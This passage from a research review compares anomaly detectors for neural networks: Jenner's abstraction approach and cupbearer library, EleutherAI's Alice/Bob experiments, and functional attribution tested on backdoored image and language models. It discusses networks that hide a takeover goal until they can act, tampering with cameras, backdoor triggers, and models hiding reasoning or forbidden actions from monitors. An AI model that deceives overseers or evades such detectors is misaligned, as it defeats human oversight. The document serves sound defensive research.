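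Some baselines suit only certain tasks. For example, further training on trusted inputs may make a network forget a backdoor, but it would not help against a network that behaves well in training because it is waiting for a chance to seize power. In that case, the trusted inputs would be ordinary training data, on which the network already behaves well.

### Predicting the truth or predicting beliefs

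One reader objected that the network might predict what people will believe instead of working out whether the diamond is safe. Let h be 1 if someone watching the camera will think the diamond is safe. On trusted inputs people are never fooled, so h always equals s, and the explanation v = h fits as well as v = s. When there is a screen, h and v are both 1, so a detector that uses v = h raises no alarm. The reader was most worried about cases where beliefs are easier for a network to learn to predict than facts. Researchers could look for signs of this inside the network, but that would require the human understanding that the method was supposed to avoid.

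Jenner agreed that this was an important difficulty and that such cases needed something more, possibly interpretability. The reply depends on whether people can, with enough effort, check that inputs haven't been tampered with. If they can, they may be able to collect trusted inputs so varied that flagging everything unlike them is acceptable. Jenner thought this could already help prevent rare but disastrous failures.

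If people can check only easy cases, the detector has to accept some harder, unfamiliar inputs as normal while still flagging tampering. Jenner pointed to a training method that Redwood Research had tried for this purpose, but it relies on assumptions about what networks tend to learn. Jenner was far from confident that such approaches would work, but solving the problem through interpretability also seemed speculative to him, and he thought one approach might succeed where the other failed.

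The first part of this reply weakens the case for abstractions, because a Gaussian may be enough if it is acceptable to flag everything unlike the trusted inputs. An abstraction might be able to ignore differences that don't matter, which would help most in the harder case, but Jenner had no firm solution for that case.

A former ARC researcher doubted that anyone could distinguish harmless new reasons from worrying ones in that case. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI system defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. No trusted input involved such robots, so the diamond is safe for a new reason, but nothing is wrong. The researcher feared that even an unfamiliar type of drill might cause a false alarm, while others at ARC expected problems only in more outlandish situations.

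Incomplete tampering tends to produce contradictions, and ARC's proposed solution relies on this. If the AI system tampers with two cameras and we remove half of its actions, one camera may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault. If we remove half of the actions in an honest defence, the robber may succeed, but the cameras will still agree. However, an honest system might also have to stop a robber from tampering with the cameras. Removing half of its actions could then make the cameras disagree, and ARC had no solution to this problem.

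The result also depends on how detailed the explanation is. A network that behaves well until it can seize power might pursue the same goal throughout, so "it did what served its goal" would explain both its good behaviour and its betrayal. Jenner concluded that an explanation must also cover why the network expects an action to serve its goal. The belief that a takeover would now succeed should then appear as a new part of the explanation.

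### The cupbearer library and Jenner's verdict

Jenner built *cupbearer*, a Python library for comparing detectors. It gives tasks and detectors a common format, so researchers can run a new detector on existing tasks or existing detectors on a new task. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, Jenner started the project in March 2023, and its last recorded update was on 9 January 2025.

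The worked example in an early release of *cupbearer* uses a simple detector based on Mahalanobis distance instead of one based on abstractions. The example trains a network to recognise handwritten digits, with a backdoor that makes it classify any image with a white top-left pixel as a zero. It then fits the detector to clean images and tests it on a mixture of clean and altered ones. The library's introductory documentation describes its detectors as baselines and does not mention any that use abstractions.

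On 1 January 2025, Jenner published a list of research mistakes from the previous two years. The first was staying too attached to the idea of using abstractions of computation for mechanistic anomaly detection. Jenner still thought "there could be something there", but had wasted a lot of time on it. Jenner should have focused on simpler baselines and been "more scared when I couldn't beat those simple baselines". Several researchers Jenner respected had given similar advice at the time.

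Jenner also counted versions of the method with some parts removed as simpler baselines. One such version of a detector based on abstractions would keep the abstraction map, drop the abstract step and fit a Gaussian to the abstract states. If it worked as well as the full detector, the consistency condition would be contributing nothing.

Jenner also regretted spending so much time on the library and trying to attract other researchers to the field before having interesting results. Jenner tended to choose experiments that the library made easy and avoid those that did not fit it, so the experiments that were run may not have been the ones where abstractions had the best chance of working.

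Jenner does not appear to have published any experiments with abstraction-based detectors. No title in a list of Jenner's posts from February 2023 to June 2024 indicates such results. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, used a modified copy of the library for the tests in *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, but those tests were a separate project. The verdict on abstractions is therefore based on Jenner's own account, which omits the tasks, the scores and the size of the gap.

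The account is still credible evidence that the versions Jenner tried had no clear advantage, because researchers have little reason to exaggerate the failure of their own ideas. But without the details, other people can't tell whether the abstractions were poor, the search for them was inadequate, or the tasks were too easy for the baselines. Jenner's list of mistakes also included not working on AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if an AI system tries to subvert them. Jenner joined Google DeepMind in February 2025 and now focuses on AI control.

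## Mechanistic and simpler anomaly detectors compared on language models

Jenner failed to beat simple baselines with abstractions but apparently published no scores. EleutherAI published scores from a related comparison of detectors on language models. Its simpler detectors use a model's activations directly, while its more mechanistic ones estimate how strongly each component affects the answer. None of them fits an abstraction or checks the consistency condition, so the results are only indirect evidence about Jenner's proposal. They show how well the baselines perform and whether detectors that use information about a model's mechanism do better.

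### Models that follow one rule for Alice and another for Bob

In 2023 EleutherAI fine-tuned language models on "quirky" sets of questions. The model had to answer as accurately as possible if the prompt named Alice, and follow a fixed but unreliable rule if it named Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives an example in which Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. Both characters reject 12 + 14 = 30, so the model's answer to that question does not show which rule it used.

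The trusted inputs contain only Alice's questions, and the detector has to flag Bob's. A simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 in the first study, but it could have done so just by detecting the name in the prompt. In 2024 EleutherAI made the task harder by using 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's. The trusted inputs had four of the Alice-like names and came from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test inputs had the other twelve names of each kind and came from the hardest quarter. A good detector had to ignore new names and harder questions but still flag the use of Bob's rule. Jenner wanted a similar detector for cases that people cannot check.

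EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a 32-layer language model, on twelve datasets. It dropped two because the model began to overfit before it learned to behave clearly differently for the two kinds of name.

### Mahalanobis distance in two dimensions and in thousands

The main baseline was again a Gaussian fit to activations, scored by Mahalanobis distance. Suppose two activations have a correlation of 0.8 on trusted inputs, so they usually rise and fall together. The table measures each activation in standard deviations from its average:

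| New input | First activation | Second activation | Ordinary squared distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| Q | 1 | −1 | 2 | 10 |

Q is closer than P to the average by ordinary distance, but its Mahalanobis distance is larger because it breaks the usual pattern, with one activation high and the other low.

When a distance is summed over thousands of activations, their normal variation can hide a real difference. Each layer of Mistral 7B passes on 4,096 activations per token. Suppose they vary independently on trusted inputs, and Bob's rule shifts just one of them by four standard deviations. The squared distance of a normal input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90, while Bob's rule adds only 16. The AUROC would be about 0.55, although someone who knew which activation to watch could exceed 0.99.

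A batch of test inputs can help find that activation. If half the batch follows Bob's rule, the variance of the shifted activation rises from 1 to 5, while the variance of each other activation stays at 1. EleutherAI's best detector for batches, quantum entropy, gives extra weight to the direction in which the test inputs vary most compared with the trusted ones. The method, which EleutherAI credits to Jenner, needs no labels showing which test inputs are anomalous. It suits this task because all of Bob's answers within a dataset follow the same rule. If every anomaly had a different cause, no single direction would stand out.

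### Attribution patching

The more mechanistic detectors rely on estimates of the effects of replacing part of the model's activations. Measuring these effects exactly takes a lot of compute because, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out, activation patching needs a separate run for every component and every input. Mistral 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each one would take 1,024 extra runs per input.

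Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. It uses a backward pass, a calculation that starts at the output and works back through the network. This gives the slope for each activation, which is the rate at which the output changes when that activation changes slightly. Then

estimated effect = slope × change in the activation

Suppose the output is max(0, a) and a is 3, so the slope is 1. Replacing a with 1 gives an estimated effect of −2, which is correct. Replacing it with −4 gives an estimate of −7, but the true effect is −3, because the output cannot fall below 0. The estimate is reliable only when the slope stays roughly constant between the original value and its replacement.

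The size of the error varies in real models. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts a much larger error in Pythia-410M than in GPT-2 for the task of naming a sentence's indirect object. A detector that uses these estimates could therefore miss an anomaly that the true effects would have revealed.

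EleutherAI estimated how the gap between the logits for "Yes" and "No" would change if each attention head's activations were replaced with their averages. This gives a list of effects for each question, and the detector flags lists that are unlike the trusted ones. In a variant called probe shift, the researchers also trained a probe to predict the model's answer from an intermediate layer. They used the difference between the estimated effects on the model's answer and on the probe's prediction.

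### The 2024 results on Mistral 7B

The table gives the average AUROC over the ten remaining datasets, using the best scoring rule that EleutherAI tried for each kind of feature:

| Features | One input at a time | With a batch of test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| Estimated effects of attention heads | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| Probe shift | 0.853 | 0.864 |

Activations had a small lead when the detector scored inputs one at a time and a larger lead when it scored batches. Detection from activations did not depend on Bob giving a different answer from Alice, since the AUROC for single inputs was 0.866 on questions where they agreed and 0.856 where they disagreed. Even the simple Gaussian could often detect an unusual mechanism when the output was ordinary.

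Results differed sharply between datasets, which the averages don't show. On seven of the ten, Mahalanobis distance on activations scored at least 0.988. All methods had trouble giving consistent results on sentiment and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Nearly all the easy questions in SciQ had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false", so even normal test inputs differed greatly from the trusted ones.

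The nli dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, was the main exception in favour of attribution. A Gaussian fit to activations scored only 0.568 there, while the best detector based on the estimated effects of attention heads scored 0.939.

An obvious next step was to combine the two kinds of feature. EleutherAI tried putting both into one list before calculating the distance, and also tried calculating separate distances and averaging them. The hemisphere dataset, which asks which hemisphere a city is in, shows the opposite pattern to nli:

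| Features, scored by Mahalanobis distance | nli | Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Estimated effects | 0.908 | 0.666 |
| Both in one list | 0.468 | 0.997 |
| Two separate scores, averaged | 0.909 | 0.851 |

The single list did well only where activations did well, probably because each layer adds thousands of activations to the list but only 32 effects. Averaging kept the advantage on nli but lost accuracy on hemispheres. Over all ten datasets, neither combination beat activations alone. Choosing the best features for each dataset could work better, but finding out which to choose would require labelled anomalies.

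EleutherAI also tried two simple methods that don't use component effects. One rephrased the question to suggest the answer "No" and measured how far the model's answer shifted. It scored 0.506, no better than guessing. The other used a probe that separates common misconceptions from true statements, and scored 0.642.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) later published these experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, with different figures. Their average for Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations is 0.816 instead of 0.871, below the best attribution score of 0.850. The change may come from how they combined the layers, since several of their tables have no combined score for this detector. Another scoring rule, which compares an input with its nearest trusted neighbours, gives activations an average of 0.846 in both reports. The small difference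 between activations and attribution on single inputs is therefore not a firm result. Activations have a larger lead on batches, where Johnston and colleagues again report 0.936.

### Weaker results on Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI had set Llama 3.1 8B aside as a check on whether the methods worked on a second model. On arithmetic they did. On the other tasks, even the best detector for each dataset usually did little better than guessing, as these figures from Johnston and colleagues show:

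| Dataset | Best AUROC on Mistral 7B | Best AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic datasets | 0.976 to 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| nli | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| SciQ | 0.642 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment | 0.760 | 0.741 |

Part of the explanation is that Llama had learned Bob's rules less well. On nli, hemispheres and SciQ, at least one of the two kinds of character did not produce the intended behaviour on the test questions, so the model may not have had a second mechanism to detect. Llama did behave differently for Bob on populations and sentiment, but detection was still poor. The population questions had another problem, an extreme shift in the answers. For Alice, the answer was "true" to every easy question and "false" to every hard one. Sentiment is the clearest failure, because the model had learned the unusual behaviour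 and the dataset had no such extreme shift.

EleutherAI found a better explanation in the hidden states, the activations that each layer passes to the next. For each layer, it took the squared distance between the average activations for Alice's questions and for Bob's, and divided it by the total variance of the activations. This measure of separation was a good predictor of how well Mahalanobis distance worked, and it was lower in Llama than in Mistral. According to Johnston and colleagues, no detector of this kind did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

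The earlier example with 4,096 independent activations gives a reason for this. Its shift of four standard deviations corresponds to a separation of about 0.004 and adds 16 to the squared distance, which is too little to detect against the normal variation of about 90. A separation of 0.1 would add more than 400, which is easy to detect. This explains why the detector failed but does not help to fix it, because researchers can measure the separation only if they know which questions are Bob's.

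More elaborate descriptions of the activations did not improve detection. EleutherAI tried the features of a sparse autoencoder and a normalising flow, a reversible function trained to turn the complicated distribution of activations into a simple one. At best, both performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. One sparse-autoencoder detector counted the features that were active on a test input but never on trusted ones. Across datasets and layers, its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Mahalanobis distance, so the two detectors succeeded and failed on almost the same datasets and layers.

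Attribution gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60 between an attribution detector and Mahalanobis distance. Johnston and colleagues found several cases in which activations did no better than chance but attribution did modestly better, while the reverse was much less common. This is the most encouraging result for detectors that use mechanisms. But attribution was worse overall. On Llama, its best average for single inputs was 0.737, compared with 0.762 for activations.

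Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. They thought such detectors might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better tests. Bob's rules are also artificial, so the scores may not carry over to anomalies that arise naturally. EleutherAI stopped prioritizing anomaly detection, but left open the possibility of returning to it if it found a substantially new approach.

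### Functional attribution

In 2026, Keenan and colleagues introduced functional attribution, which measures how far trusted examples account for a model's output, without examining activations. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and checks whether the model's behavior on a new input changes in the same way as its behavior on the trusted inputs. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should affect both.

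For example, network A computes the distance between x and y. Slightly changing the weights of h₁ changes the outputs for (7, 4) and (9, 1), because both depend on h₁, but not the output for (2, 6), which comes through h₂.

The method has four steps:

1. Run the original model and record its answer to each trusted input and to the new one.
2. Change the weights slightly, many times over. A separate set of trusted inputs steers the changes towards weights that still handle normal inputs well.
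3. After each change, calculate the loss for every input. The loss rises as the recorded answer becomes less probable.
4. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input, and flag the new input if the average correlation is low.

With four changes to the weights and invented losses, the calculation might look like this:

| Change | Trusted input | Normal new input | Anomalous new input |
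|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with trusted input | 1 | 0.99 | 0 |

The recorded answer does not have to be correct, so the method can be applied to new inputs without their correct answers. It also needs no abstraction map or proposed algorithm. It uses some information about the mechanism, namely which weights an output depends on, but does not explain the steps of the computation.

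Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors. For image classifiers they used a rating that combines two effects of a defence:

rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A detector that cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points scores 0.96.

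Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, the best version of functional attribution averaged 0.93. The next best method, STRIP, which blends each image with clean ones and checks how certain the predictions remain, averaged 0.83. Two other versions of functional attribution averaged 0.89 and 0.91, so the lead did not depend on choosing the best version. With a whole batch of test images, the average rose to 0.97. For both functional attribution and STRIP, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold with the highest rating, which requires knowledge of the triggers that a user would not have. When the attacker had altered only one training image in 1,000, functional attribution had a smaller lead, scoring 0.63 to STRIP's 0.59.

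On language models, the competing methods were Mahalanobis distance and three others that use activations. In most tests, a tag in the prompt triggered a fixed hostile reply. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based method | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
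| Gemma 2 2B, tag, after 1,024 training examples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag, after 4,096 training examples | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's occupation | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The advantage was largest for the occupation trigger, which the model has to infer from the text. But these tests did not include an even simpler baseline, a filter that searches the output for the hostile reply. Keenan and colleagues scored only the triggered prompts that produced this reply, and it was always the same sentence, so the filter would have found every case. The image results are better evidence that a method recognises unusual mechanisms, because a triggered image receives an ordinary label that a filter on outputs would accept.

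Keenan and colleagues also tried EleutherAI's addition task, with Alice's questions as the trusted inputs. Functional attribution separated Alice from Bob perfectly, although both give only the answers "True" and "False". But this test used only the two original names, and its questions were no harder than the training questions. Mahalanobis distance had already scored 1.000 on addition in EleutherAI's harder version, so a comparison on nli or sentiment, with new names and harder questions, would be more informative.

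Functional attribution also reacts to unfamiliar inputs. When Keenan and colleagues gave pictures of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles, the pictures formed separate groups. The researchers count this as a further use of the method, but it could cause false alarms in a detector that should ignore harmless novelty.

Functional attribution is much slower than a Gaussian detector. With 1,000 changes to the weights, scoring one input took about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based methods on Gemma. Tests on images suggest that 250 changes might be enough. Keenan and colleagues propose running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This would save time, but functional attribution could not then catch anomalies that the faster detector missed.

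### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

Laboratories also have to decide how much effort to put into explaining mechanisms in detail. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

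One reason is that monitoring a model by reading its outputs and written reasoning may become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes the need for monitors that inspect activations directly more urgent. Another reason is that people need to investigate unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on finding out what led the model to act as it did.

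The change is evidence of where one laboratory expects its research to be useful soon. Lindsey's reasons for it concern the needs of current safety work, not a comparison between detectors, so it does not test abstractions. The team still pursues simplified descriptions, since its new directions include describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.
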